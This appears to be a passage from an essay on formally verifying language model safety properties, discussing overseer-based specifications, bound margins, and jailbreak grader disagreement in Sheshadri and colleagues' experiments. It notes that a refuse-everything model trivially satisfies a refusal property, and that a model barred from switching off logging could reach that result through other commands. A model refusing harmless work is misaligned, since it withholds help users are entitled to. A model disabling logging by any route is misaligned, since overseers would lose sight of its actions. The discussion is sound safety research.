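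Christiano had already agreed that specification looks more like an unfixable problem than computation does. He narrowed the task by setting aside mere incompetence and requiring only that the model never give an output that a smarter person or system overseeing it would recognise as catastrophic. He then suggested several ways to obtain a specification, but considered none of them satisfactory on its own.

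#### A slow overseer as the specification

One suggestion is to train a model of the overseer and use it as the specification. This model can be slow, because it doesn't have to run once the verified model is in use. If the slow model is reliable, verifying a fast model against it would make the fast model reliable too.

Christiano answered the reader's worry about compute by saying that a specification that takes somewhat more compute than the model should make verification only somewhat more compute-intensive. The reader accepted this but suspected that a worst-case guarantee would require evaluating the model and the specification far more times than training does. The methods in this field avoid much of that computation because bound propagation doesn't evaluate the specification point by point. If the overseer is a network, the verifier can propagate a whole region through it at once.

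The difficulty is that the verifier would have to bound the model and the overseer together. Bounds get looser with every layer, so a large overseer would make them less precise as well as slower to compute. The overseer also reads text, whose tokens can change abruptly as the activations vary, and the verifier would have to account for every text that could result. The refusal proof above offers a way around this for small regions. Once a verifier has proved that the reply is the same throughout a region, the overseer has only one text to judge, and a human can judge it instead.

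In either case, the proof would be only as reliable as the overseer. Christiano acknowledges that his suggestion moves the problem to the overseer's model. If the overseer were one of the automatic graders that researchers now use to recognise harmful replies, a proof that it approves of every reply would not settle whether the replies are safe. Sheshadri and colleagues scored their jailbreak experiments with two such graders, and the results differed widely. For suffix attacks on the original Llama 3 8B, the success rate was 19.7% according to one grader and 59.6% according to the other. With many examples of compliance added to the attack on Llama 2 7B, the rates were 20.8% and 94.9%. Even the stricter grader was often wrong. After reading the replies, the researchers estimated that in some cases most of the successes it reported were false.

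#### An easy property with slack

Christiano answered that verification may add few consultations if the property is easy and the behaviour being trained is hard. He calls a property easy if a random model would satisfy it, or if any given model is close to one that satisfies it. The trained model could then satisfy the property by a wide margin.

A larger margin makes a property easier to prove with loose bounds. Suppose that on an unperturbed prompt, the first token of a refusal scores 12 points higher than any other token, and that perturbations can reduce this lead by at most 4. A verifier that can only prove that the reduction is at most 10 would still prove that the refusal token stays on top. If the initial lead were 8, the same verifier would fail, even though the token would still stay on top.

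Experiments have to show whether a useful model can easily satisfy a property, and the LAT results are mixed. Sheshadri and colleagues made Llama 3 8B much harder to jailbreak with only a small loss of general knowledge. But the Llama 3.1 8B model that reached a safety score of 99.8 had largely stopped following instructions, and neither model had to satisfy a bound. A model that refuses everything satisfies the refusal property by a very wide margin, so a second property must require help with harmless prompts, and it is no longer easy to satisfy both.

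This reply partly answers the objection about cost, but it does much less to supply a specification. Most useful models might well satisfy "never helps to cause a catastrophe" with room to spare, yet nobody can express that rule as a limit on token scores. The best candidates are probably narrow rules for models that act through a fixed set of commands. For example, "never issues the command that switches off logging" is a limit on a few token scores, and ordinary work rarely brings a model close to breaking it. A verifier would still have to cover every situation in which the model might issue the command, and the rule wouldn't stop the model from achieving the same result with other commands.
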